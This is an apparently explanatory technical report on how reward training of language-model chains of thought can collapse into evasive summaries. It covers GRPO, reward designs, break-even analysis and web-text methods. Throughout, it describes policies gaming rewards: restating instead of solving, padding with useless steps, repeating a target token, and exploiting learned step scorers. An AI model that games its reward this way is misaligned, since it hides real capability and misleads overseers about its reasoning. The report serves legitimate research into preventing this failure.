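# Why reward-trained chains of thought can turn into summaries instead of attempts to solve the problem

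## How a chain of thought is trained by reward, and what collapse into summary looks like

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Researchers who train models by reward call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over all the texts it could write.

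A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it gives its answer. The technique began as a way of prompting. Bista (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that asking large models for intermediate steps raised their scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. But prompting only draws on habits that a model already has, and improving them takes training. Ordinary training needs examples, and Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that raw training data rarely contains written-out chains of thought. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model writes its own chains. Each chain gets a number, called a reward, and training makes the kinds of chain with higher rewards more likely.

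Training a chain of thought by reward does not always produce a better problem-solver. When a wrong step loses more reward than safely restating the question, the policy can collapse into summary, meaning that it drifts towards restating the question and stops taking the steps needed to solve it. There are few direct reports of this collapse, and several other failures in reward training look superficially similar.

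### One round of training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Most reward training on problems whose answers a program can check now uses it (*Self-Evolution Reasoner*, 2026).

A round starts with one question, for which the current policy writes several chains of thought, each with its answer. One such sample is a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question; Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used 16. A program or a second model then gives each rollout a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the group. The difference is the rollout's advantage:

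$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The update then raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, more strongly the further the advantage lies from zero. A limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities keeps any single update small. After the update the changed policy writes fresh rollouts for other questions, and the cycle repeats.

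Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 rollouts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If only one rollout were right, its advantage would be 15/16, or about 0.94. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general formula for a right rollout's advantage as $1 - c/k$, where $c$ of the $k$ rollouts are right. The fewer right rollouts there are, the more strongly each one is reinforced. If none is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

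Subtracting the average reward corrects for difficulty. In Bista's example, a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic, and comparing rollouts only with others on the same question accounts for this. But it also makes the signal purely relative, so even a rollout with no merit, such as dull text in a group of failed attempts, can become more probable if it scores above the group's average.

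The original version of the algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58. When all the rewards in a group are close together, this division makes tiny differences produce full-sized updates. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a method for questions with a fixed set of options, omits the division for that reason.

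The other difference is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two policies spread probability over texts, and it is zero when they are identical. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the divergence between the current policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, to discourage drift. The multiple was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the run that Guo and colleagues describe, where the developers also replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Some recent work, such as *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), drops the penalty. If the starting model works through its problems, a KL penalty should slow a slide into summary. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it slows an equally large change towards better reasoning just as much.

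### Where the reward comes from

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A program compares a number with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests. Some set-ups give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Others, like *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), use +1 and −1. With only two possible results, the choice between these scales hardly matters, because subtracting the average reward cancels the shift between them.

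A likelihood reward is the probability, or log probability, that the model assigns to a known text after writing a chain of thought. The text is one that should follow the chain, such as a reference answer or the next words of a web page, so the reward needs no checker. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare several such rewards on reference answers, while *RLP* (2025) uses ordinary pretraining text and rewards a chain for how much it improves the prediction of the next token.

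Step scores come from a process reward model, a second model trained to rate each step of a chain. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that a scorer trained on step-by-step judgements picked correct solutions out of a large pool better than one trained on final answers. *DeepSeekMath* uses step scores for training instead of selection. In its step-score version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the chain.

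The three families of reward differ in how closely they track success. An outcome reward is hard to game when the checker is sound, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, but it doesn't show which steps helped. Step scores do, but they rely on a learned model whose errors a policy can learn to exploit. A likelihood reward falls between the two. It scores the chain against a real text, but it can reward a chain that merely avoids making the prediction worse.

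### One question, three rollouts

Here is an invented word problem. A bakery bakes 96 rolls, sells a third of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon, and packs the unsold rolls in bags of four. How many bags does it fill? The answer is 8. Suppose the policy writes these rollouts and training uses an outcome reward of 1 or 0.

| Rollout | Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
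|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | A third of 96 is 32, so 64 rolls remain at noon. Half of 64 is 32, so 32 remain at closing. 32 ÷ 4 = 8. | 8 | 1 | +2/3 |
| Attempt with one error | A third of 96 is 32. Half of 96 is 48. 96 − 32 − 48 = 16, so 16 rolls remain. 16 ÷ 4 = 4. | 4 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Evasive summary | The bakery starts with 96 rolls. It sells a third of them in the morning and then half of what remains in the afternoon. The unsold rolls go into bags of four, so the number of bags depends on how many rolls are left at the end of the day. | 6 | 0 | −1/3 |

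The key step in this problem is calculating "half of the remainder." The second chain takes half of the whole batch instead and carries that mistake through the rest of its calculation. Every sentence in the summary is true, but none of them brings the answer closer, and the 6 at the end is a guess.

Here the update raises the probability of the correct attempt and pushes the other two down equally. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, whatever that token contributed, which *FIPO* (2026) aims to change. So the failed attempt's correct opening line, "A third of 96 is 32", loses probability along with the bad line after it. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment, and plain GRPO with an outcome reward relies on averaging over many rollouts to do it.

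This reward doesn't favour a summary over a failed attempt, but other rewards can. One such reward is based on the probability the model gives to the true answer, 8. After the failed attempt, the model is nearly certain of 4 and gives 8 almost no probability, whereas after the summary, 8 is still one of several plausible numbers. A reward that scores each step can also favour the summary, because only the attempt contains a false line.

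One such group changes the policy very little, but collapse builds up over thousands of them. Summaries take up a growing share of the rollouts, and correct attempts, the only samples that could reverse the trend, appear in fewer and fewer groups. The average reward may still rise, because each summary scores better than the failed attempt it replaced, so a developer who watches only the reward curve could miss the change. Recovering from collapse is harder than falling into it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how, when a reward gives most rollouts in a group the same score, their advantages shrink towards zero, however many of them are wrong. An outcome reward therefore provides very little training signal to a policy that writes only summaries.

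### What makes a summary evasive

An attempt is a chain of thought that takes a step the solution needs and that could be wrong. An evasive summary restates the question or earlier steps without trying the hard step. It has to be defined by what it omits, because what it does include is correct. A practical test is to look for a line that the answer depends on and that a teacher could mark wrong. "64 rolls remain at noon" passes this test, but "The unsold rolls go into bags of four" fails because it only repeats the question.

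A chain of thought's length doesn't determine whether it is an attempt or a summary. The four numbers "96, 64, 32, 8" are a complete attempt, and the summary in the table would still be a summary if it ran to a page. Bista makes the general point that reasoning depends on whether the intermediate steps lead towards a result that someone can verify, not on how long the text is.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction in formal terms. It defines a chain of thought as vacuous if it only rephrases the context, and meaningful if at least one intermediate step contributes relevant information. The distinction that matters for collapse is slightly different, because a chain can contribute information and still be evasive. A chain that works out "a third of 96 is 32" and then goes back to describing bags is not vacuous,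 but it is evasive because a reader would not learn how many rolls were left.

Which step counts as hard depends on the model. No step in the bakery problem would be hard for a leading model of 2026, but a small model might go wrong at the same step as the second rollout. "Evasive" describes only the text, because reward training can produce evasive chains without anything in the model that amounts to a wish to dodge the question. Restating is not a fault in itself, since many good solutions begin by setting out what the question gives.

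### Five neighbours

Overlong reasoning, or "overthinking", is the easiest problem to distinguish from collapse into summary. The chain works through the hard step but then continues, rechecking a right answer or starting again by another method. Guo and colleagues still saw this in DeepSeek-R1 on simple questions. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with length and then falls, and wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones (partly, perhaps, because hard questions both lengthen the chain and make a wrong answer more likely). Developers can treat overthinking by ending the chain sooner, but this would only shorten an evasive summary. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reviews ways of ending chains sooner.

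*SEER* (2025) describes models that loop, generating the same or redundant segments repeatedly instead of progressing towards a solution. If the loop begins before the hard step, its content is hard to distinguish from that of a summary. But looping is most prominent when the sampling procedure nearly always picks the most probable token, so sampling is partly responsible, and a loop alone is weak evidence about the reward.

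Length collapse is the shrinking of chains to a few tokens during training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw chains fall to about ten tokens, including formatting. Like a summary, a chain that short usually leaves the hard step untried, but it has no text that could be mistaken for reasoning, and a token count is enough to detect it. *StartLux-Decision* treats any chain that ends within eight tokens as empty and gives it zero reward. The bakery summary would pass that check. A short chain also doesn't always mean that mistakes were lowering the reward. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports length collapse in earlier methods for reducing overthinking, and a common method is to penalise long responses, which directly rewards brevity.

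Padding fills the chain with steps that are true and new but useless, such as noting that 96 is even, that it is 4 less than 100, or that a third of it is less than half of it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of models that raise their reward without becoming more accurate, either by inserting many correct but unnecessary steps or by writing extremely few. Unlike a summary, padding adds statements that were not in the question, and it can surround a complete solution. But when padding replaces the hard step, it leaves the problem unsolved, as a summary does.

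A model can also decline openly by writing that it cannot solve the problem. The reader then knows that the hard step is missing and can look elsewhere, whereas an evasive summary gives an answer as though reasoning had led to it. Some rewards score declining between a right answer and a wrong one, which makes it a third option for the policy alongside attempting the problem and guessing.

Overlong reasoning is a different problem with its own remedies. This report treats length collapse, padding and declining return in the experiments below as related outcomes of the same incentive, because each can let the policy avoid a step that might be wrong.

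## When a summary earns more than an attempt

Avoiding a risky step pays when attempts fail often enough. To see how often that is, suppose the policy can write only two kinds of chain, an attempt or an evasive summary. An attempt succeeds with probability $q$. Success gains $g$ and failure loses $l$, while a summary always earns $s$. All three amounts are changes from the reward for answering with no reasoning. On average an attempt earns $qg - (1-q)l$, which is more than $s$ only if

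$$q > q^* = \frac{l+s}{g+l}$$

Here $q^*$ is the break-even success rate. It rises when mistakes are penalized more or summaries earn more reward, and it falls when success is rewarded more. If $q^*$ is 70%, a policy whose attempts succeed 60% of the time earns more reward by restating the question.

### The same chains under two rewards

Suppose a model gives the known answer to a question a probability of 0.20 without any reasoning. A correct attempt raises the probability to 0.90, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.01. A summary raises it slightly, to 0.25, because it sets out the facts. The table shows each chain's reward, calculated both as the natural logarithm of the probability and as the probability itself.

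| Chain of thought | Probability of the known answer | Change in log probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | 0.90 | +1.50 | +0.70 |
| Wrong attempt | 0.01 | −3.00 | −0.19 |
| Summary | 0.25 | +0.22 | +0.05 |

Under the log-probability reward, the break-even solve rate is (3.00 + 0.22)/(1.50 + 3.00), or about 72%. Under the probability reward, it is (0.19 + 0.05)/(0.70 + 0.19), or about 27%. A model that solves half of such questions therefore earns more by summarising under the log-probability reward and by attempting under the probability reward, even though its chains and answers are the same in both cases. Neither the starting probability of 0.20 nor the group average that GRPO subtracts changes the break-even rate, because each shifts every reward equally.

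The two rewards differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a wrong attempt left the known answer at 0.001 instead of 0.01, break-even would rise from 72% to 81% under the log-probability reward, but only from 27% to 28% under the probability reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly note that, for trained models, a probability reward barely changes whether a wrong model gives the right answer a chance of 0.01 or 0, whereas log-probability training teaches models to avoid being confidently wrong. Writing a summary is one way to avoid confident mistakes. Their measurements of chain length partly fit this account, since log-probability rewards shortened chains early in training.

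Break-even also depends on how easy the answer is to guess, so summaries do best relative to attempts on questions with few plausible answers. If the known answer had a probability of 0.02 after the summary, as it might when the answer could be any of dozens of numbers, break-even would be about 15% under the log-probability reward and 1% under the probability reward.

An ordinary outcome reward has the same break-even as the probability reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. If only one answer is correct and the model samples its answer after writing the chain, a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other has an average equal to the probability of the correct answer. After the summary above, the sampled answer earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, while the probability reward is always 0.25. Zhou and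 colleagues prove that removing this randomness never makes the training signal noisier. Removing it also doesn't change which kind of chain earns more on average.

The logarithm raises break-even because it penalises variation between chains. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different goal, the logarithm of the answer's average probability over all the chains a policy might write. The average of the logarithms is never higher than this, and the two are equal only if every chain gives the answer the same probability. In the example, every summary leaves the answer at 0.25, so both measures are −1.39. If half of the attempts succeed, the answer's average probability is 0.455, whose logarithm is −0.79, so attempts do better than summaries by the paper's goal. But the average of their logarithms is −2.36, so the log-probability reward favours the summary.

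Tang and colleagues narrow this gap by averaging the probabilities of several chains before taking the logarithm. In this example, attempts in groups of two score −1.57 on average, which is still worse than the summary. Attempts in groups of four average −1.05, which is better than the summary.

### How the policy gets stuck

If $q$ could never change, a policy below break-even would be right to summarise, since no other mix of chains would earn more. But practice can raise $q$, and only attempts provide practice. Let $a$ be the share of rollouts that are attempts. The expected reward is

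$$J = a\,[qg - (1-q)l] + (1-a)s = s + a(g+l)(q - q^*)$$

The slope of $J$ with respect to $a$, the frequency of attempts, is $(g+l)(q-q^*)$. When $q$ is below the break-even value $q^*$, this slope is negative, so training makes attempts rarer. The slope with respect to $q$ is $a(g+l)$, which is positive as long as the policy makes any attempts, so training also improves them. But this second slope shrinks as attempts become rarer and reaches zero when they stop.

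A policy that only summarises, with $q$ below break-even, is therefore at a local optimum, because no small change to $a$ or $q$ raises its reward. Under the log-probability reward in the example it earns 0.22, while a policy that always attempted and always succeeded would earn 1.50. While the policy never attempts, changing $q$ alone has no effect on the reward, so training on this reward gives no gradient towards a higher $q$. If something else raised $q$ past break-even, such as training on easier questions, the policy would lose no reward along the way and could then earn more by attempting more often.

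A crude training rule shows the two slopes at work. At each update, move $a$ by 0.1 times its slope and $q$ by 0.01 times its slope. The second step is smaller because choosing a different kind of chain seems easier to learn than carrying it out well. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared models before and after reward training on arithmetic and mathematics problems. Training greatly changed how often the models used each pattern of reasoning, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes stayed about the same. (This is rough evidence, because a language model sorted most of the chains into patterns.)

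Here are two policies under the log-probability reward. Both begin by attempting half of the time, but their attempts succeed at different rates.

| Update | First policy: attempts | Success rate | Average reward | Second policy: attempts | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | −0.49 | 50% | 65% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 36% | 42% | −0.25 | 47% | 67% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 23% | 44% | −0.06 | 45% | 69% | 0.18 |
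| 3 | 10% | 45% | 0.10 | 44% | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0% | 45% | 0.22 | 44% | 73% | 0.26 |

The first policy's attempts improve at every update, but they disappear long before their success rate reaches 72%. The second policy starts close enough to 72% that its success rate passes this break-even point at the fourth update, and from then on its attempts become better and more common. At the fourth update, the two policies earn almost the same reward, and the first has gained far more since the start, although it no longer attempts the problem.

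The result depends on the reward and the step sizes. Under the probability reward, 40% is already above break-even, so both policies would attempt more often from the first update. Under the log-probability reward, the first policy would also escape summarizing if $q$ moved as fast as $a$.

The risk is greatest early in training, when most attempts still fail. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem.

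That paper (2026) tested 50 reward functions and attributes a common fault to harsh penalties that apply whether or not the answer is right. These penalties dominate the updates before the policy finds any behaviour that earns a high reward. In the formula above, they make $l$ large while $q$ is still small.

### Why escape is slow

The rule in the table cuts attempts to exactly zero. A language model can't do that, because it turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax, a function that gives every possible text some chance. The model therefore still makes a few attempts, but it learns very little from them.

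Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trace the problem to a policy generating its own training data. In their simplest example, the policy makes the correct choice with probability $u$. The learning signal for that choice is proportional to $u(1-u)$ under reward training and to $1-u$ under supervised training, where the examples come from outside. When $u$ is 0.01, the signal is a hundred times weaker under reward training.

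*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the result a "gravity well", in which training drifts towards an inferior choice and then moves only slowly towards the best one. In a simulation with a single decision, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) found that a policy with a bad starting point stayed near an inferior choice for about 8 million updates. A bonus for keeping choices varied made the policy converge much faster. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem where the delays are even worse.

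The model with $a$ and $q$ behaves similarly once it includes the softmax. While $q$ is below break-even, the share of attempts after $t$ updates falls roughly as $1/t$. Total practice is the sum of these shares, so it grows like the logarithm of $t$. Since the logarithm has no upper limit, $q$ eventually passes break-even, but doubling the practice requires squaring the number of updates.

This calculation also assumes that each update uses the exact average over all possible rollouts, whereas real training uses samples. If 1% of rollouts are attempts, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain one or more, and the model gets no practice at attempting the problem from the other groups.

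### When a worse pattern slows training

Chen and colleagues prove a more general result about competing patterns of reasoning. In their model, the policy picks a pattern and then gives a right or wrong answer, for a reward of 1 or 0. Each pattern has a fixed success rate. The policy has a separate adjustable score for each pattern, and training follows the exact average slope in very small steps, with no KL penalty. The score of a pattern then changes at the rate

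$$\pi\,(p - A)$$

where $\pi$ is the pattern's current share of rollouts, $p$ is its success rate and $A$ is the policy's average accuracy. Any pattern that beats the average gains, even if a better one exists.

If the starting accuracy is higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best, only the best pattern gains share. Its share comes within $\epsilon$ of 100% in training time at most proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Training can be much slower if the second-best pattern also beats the starting accuracy. A common pattern with a small advantage can then gain share faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

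Suppose that a policy facing yes-or-no questions writes summaries 70% of the time, careless attempts 25% of the time and careful attempts 5% of the time, the same shares that Chen and colleagues use in a worked case. If these succeed 50%, 10% and 90% of the time, respectively, the average accuracy is 42%. The summary's score then rises at 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.056, more than twice as fast as the careful attempt's, at 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.024. When the equations are solved numerically, summaries grow to almost 90% of rollouts while careful attempts stay near 5%. Accuracy improves throughout, mainly because summaries replace careless attempts. Once accuracy passes 50%, summaries succeed less often than the average rollout, and careful attempts take over.

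The theorem gives a time by which this slow stage must end. That time can grow faster than exponentially with $\gamma$, the combined share of all patterns except the second-best, divided by the share of the best. Here $\gamma$ is (0.05 + 0.25)/0.05 = 6, and the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{26}$ units of training time. In the numerical solution, the slow stage ends after fewer than 50 units. The theorem therefore guarantees that the slow stage ends, but it doesn't show that the stage has to be long.

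This is evidence against permanent collapse wherever attempts already succeed more often than guesses made after a summary. It is weaker evidence where attempts would improve only with practice, because the theorem assumes that success rates stay fixed. If attempts currently succeed less often than those guesses, summarising is the best pattern in this model, and training converges to it.

A KL penalty would do little to preserve attempts. Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting odds between two patterns by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their average rewards and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Under the log-probability reward, an attempt with a 40% chance of success earns 1.42 less than a summary. At the strength of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds of an attempt would shrink by a factor of more than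 $10^{15}$.

### When the skill itself declines

Collapse can be permanent if the skill that attempts depend on gets worse during training. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove this for a very small problem. The question is either 1 or 2, with equal chance, and the model writes two numbers, each of which is also 1 or 2. The checker always accepts "1, 1", accepts "2, 2" only when the question is 1, which is half of the time, and rejects every mixed pair.

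Suppose the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step. Starting with 1 succeeds with probability $p$, because the second number must also be 1. Starting with 2 succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. Starting with 1 is therefore better only if $p$ is above 1/3. If $p$ is lower, training makes the right first step rarer, which makes the right second step less useful, so the second step becomes rarer too. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the success rate settles at 50% if $p$ starts below 1/3 and reaches 100% if it starts above. This holds even with unlimited samples at every update, so unlucky sampling doesn't cause the 50% result.

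Writing two 2s is a mediocre habit rather than a summary, but it creates the same kind of trap, because the value of a first step depends on a later skill that training is also changing. In the model with $a$ and $q$, by contrast, $q$ never falls, so that policy eventually escapes. Whether a language model's collapse would be permanent therefore depends largely on whether it gets worse at the hard step while it writes summaries.

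Schaul and colleagues give a reason to think it might. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so learning one can make it worse at another. But they demonstrate this only on a toy problem, and Barzilai and colleagues expect most real reasoning problems to be easier to learn than their own example. A partly correct chain often still leads to the right answer, which gives each correct step an advantage of its own. They prove that when every correct step has such an advantage, training finds the full solution in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length.

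### What the two-choice model leaves out

The break-even calculation treats the answer probabilities as fixed, but likelihood training changes them. The second part of Tang and colleagues' update directly trains the model to give the known answer after whatever chain it has written. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a chain ends with 7 apples when the right answer is 6. A log-probability objective still trains the model to answer 6 after that chain, whereas their method gives such a mismatch little weight.

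This second part can raise or lower break-even. If it raised the known answer's probability after a summary from 0.25 to 0.40, break-even under the log-probability reward would rise from 72% to 82%. If it instead raised the probability after a wrong attempt from 0.01 to 0.05, break-even would fall to 56%.

Real chains also mix restating with attempting. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) analyses outcome rewards token by token and shows that a token has a positive advantage exactly when it raises the chance of reaching a correct answer. By this measure, restating the question gets credit if it makes a later attempt more likely to succeed. Each step of a reliable derivation also gets credit, because it brings the answer closer. GRPO only approximates this, since it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

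Finally, using a single $q$ ignores differences between questions. A policy that could recognise easy questions would have a separate break-even test for each kind, and might attempt the easy ones and summarise only the hard ones. It would then keep practising on the easy questions, and if the skill carried over, its success rate on the hard ones could rise past the break-even point even though it never attempted them.

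## Learning to reason from web text: Reasoning Advantage and the methods that followed

Collections of questions with known answers are small compared with the text used to pretrain language models. Ordinary documents could supply far more training material if they also supplied the reward. In this set-up, the model reads the start of a passage and writes a chain of thought, which is rewarded if it helps predict the text that follows. But on any passage, the model can avoid risky guesses by restating what it has just read.

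In *On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Foster, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked which reward function suits this kind of training. They found that the choice affects what reasoning a model learns and where in a text reasoning is rewarded. They also proposed a reward function called Reasoning Advantage. It helped a model improve its own chains of thought on free-form questions, whose answers are prose that a program can't easily check.

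Foster and colleagues then tried Reasoning Advantage on general text, training offline from a fixed set of chains. In their abstract, they report no comparable success there and recommend more powerful training algorithms, possibly online ones that explore a wider range of chains. They present the problem as one of exploration and don't mention collapse into summary in the abstract. Poor exploration could mean that the model had settled on summarizing, but it could also mean that the model kept writing much the same chains as before training.

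### Fixed chains and fresh chains

Offline training can only use chains that already exist. If the model gets a hard step right in one chain out of a thousand, a fixed set of 16 chains for a passage has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. Training on the same set again can make an existing success more likely, but it can't add a better chain to the set. Online training samples new chains after each update, so if the success rate rises to one in ten, 81% of new sets of 16 will contain a success.

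Fresh sampling has a drawback, though: an online policy that drifts towards summaries writes fewer and fewer attempts to learn from. If 30% of the chains in a fixed set are attempts, that share stays the same after a thousand updates. (Some offline algorithms give less weight to chains that the current policy rarely writes, which removes part of this protection.) Online training should therefore help a policy whose attempts already get more reward than its summaries, but it could make a policy whose attempts get less reward collapse into summaries faster.

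Three methods from 2025 sample their chains online, and all three papers report gains from ordinary text or something close to it. *RLP* scores a chain by how much it raises the log probability of the next token. Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for predicting the next token correctly. RLPT, from *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), has the model predict a whole sentence, and a second model judges whether the prediction has the right meaning.

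| | RLP | Reinforcement Pre-Training | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to predict | One token, at a random place in each document | The next token, at places where a small model was unsure | The next sentence, or a missing sentence in the middle |
| Reward | Gain in log probability over a model that doesn't think | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 1 for a match in meaning, otherwise 0 |
| Lowest possible reward | No limit | 0 | 0 |
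| Starting model | Base models with 1.7, 12 and 14 billion parameters | A 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason | Base models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, after a warm start |
| Chains per passage | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The warm start in RLPT is supervised training on instruction-following data, because a base model has learned only to predict text and would not reliably follow the request to reason and then predict. None of the three methods uses a KL penalty in its main runs.

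### A reward measured against not thinking

*RLP* is the closest of the three to the log-probability reward in the break-even calculation. The model writes 16 chains, which the paper calls thoughts, at a randomly chosen place in a document. After each thought, the same model assigns a probability to the token that really comes next. A second, slowly changing copy of the model assigns a probability to that token without any thought. The reward for a thought $c$ is

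$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x \mid h, c) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the text so far, $x$ is the real next token, $\theta$ stands for the current model and $\phi$ for the copy. After every update, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model. The update itself acts only on the tokens of the thoughts. It does not directly train the model to predict the next token after a thought, as the method of Tang and colleagues does with known answers.

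The paper uses a slow copy because a frozen one would fall too far behind the model to be a fair comparison, while one that kept pace would shrink the reward towards zero and "invite degenerate strategies". But in the algorithm as printed, the copy doesn't affect what the model learns. The copy's probability is the same for all 16 thoughts about a token, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward.

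An invented example shows the cancellation. A page reads "The bakery baked 96 rolls and sold a third of them, which left", and the next number, 64, counts as one token. The model writes three thoughts, and the advantage includes RLP's correction factor for small groups, which is 3/2 here.

| Thought | Probability of 64 | Reward if the copy gives 64 a chance of 0.10 | Reward if the copy gives it 0.50 | Advantage in both cases |
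|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes away a third and gets 64 | 0.80 | +2.08 | +0.47 | +3.14 |
| Takes away half and gets 48 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −3.91 | −3.43 |
| Restates the sentence | 0.12 | +0.18 | −1.43 | +0.29 |

If the copy gives 64 a probability of 0.50, the restating thought makes the prediction much worse than no thought, but the thought's advantage is still positive because the failed attempt did worse. A developer can therefore use the comparison with not thinking to check whether thoughts help on average, but the comparison can't stop the policy from drifting towards summaries.

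*RLP* tested four speeds for the copy, and overall benchmark scores ranged only from 38.8 to 39.5. If the software follows the printed algorithm, these differences are due to chance. Other differences in the paper of less than a point may also be due to chance.

The paper proves that reinforcing the least bad thought in a bad group still raises the expected reward, at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. In its numerical example, four thoughts all make the prediction worse, with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. One update raises the best thought's share from 25% to 29% and the average reward from −0.550 to −0.528. Over the next two rounds, the best thought's reward rises to −0.10 and then to +0.05, so it now improves the prediction.

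The proof holds for small updates, but it doesn't show whether the surviving thoughts are attempts. In the simulation of the two-choice model, the policy that began with a 40% success rate also gained reward at every update, even as its attempts disappeared. The rise from −0.30 to +0.05 is also assumed for the illustration rather than proved. That assumption seems reasonable for a clumsy attempt, which can improve with practice. A restatement has much less room to improve, because the model still makes the prediction much as it would have without it.

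Choosing tokens at random adds another reason for caution, because many tokens in ordinary text are easy. If the model already gives the next token a probability of 0.95, a perfect thought gains only 0.05 in log-probability, while a distracting thought that lowers the probability to 0.50 loses 0.64. Restating is sensible there, because the prediction involves no hard step to evade. But the habit could carry over to harder tokens. Dong and colleagues filter out most of the easy tokens by first running a small model over the text and keeping the positions where its predictions are uncertain.

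### Rewards that cannot fall below zero

In Reinforcement Pre-Training, the model writes a thought and then predicts the text that follows. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. As with other outcome rewards of 0 or 1, an attempt to solve the problem does worse than a summary only if the prediction after the summary is correct more often.

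Dong and colleagues measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token in competition mathematics texts at three levels of difficulty. At the start of training, the model did much worse when it thought first than when it guessed immediately.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without thinking | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, after thinking | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
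| Trained model, after thinking | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% could come from thoughts that no longer disrupt the model's answer, rather than from better reasoning. The model would score about 42% if its thought only restated the passage and it then made the same guess it would have made without thinking. The remaining three or four points could come from useful reasoning or from practice on this type of text, since the training and test passages came from the same collection of problems and solutions.

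These figures also show that a policy can improve from a very low success rate when mistakes aren't penalized. Dong and colleagues tried seven wordings of the prompt before training. At least one of eight predictions was right at 8.5% to 19% of the places tested, depending on the wording. At these rates, the model would have learned nothing from most groups, yet its accuracy still rose.

RLPT also gives a reward of 1 or 0, but its target is a sentence, which can be phrased in many ways. Li and colleagues therefore ask a judging model whether the prediction means the same as the start of the real continuation. Comparing the prediction with only the next sentence proved too strict, because the model often predicted several sentences at once. They therefore give the judge several sentences of the real text. The method has two tasks. In one, the model continues a passage, and in the other, it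 fills a gap and is shown the sentence after the gap.

A prediction that only repeats the passage would rarely pass this test, except where the author repeats a point. But the judge evaluates only the prediction, so a thought that only restates the passage could still earn 1 if the model then writes the most natural next sentence.

Removing the penalty eliminates one cause of collapse, but Dong and colleagues defend the exact-match reward for a different reason. They write that an earlier method, which rewarded thoughts for making the next token easier to predict, tended to fall to a shortcut in which the thought repeats the target token. A model that suspects the next word is "rose" can make "rose" more probable by writing it several times, since language models often repeat recent words. A probability-based reward can therefore encourage guesses with no reasoning behind them as well as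 evasive summaries that avoid guessing, depending on how often the guesses are right.

### How large the gains are

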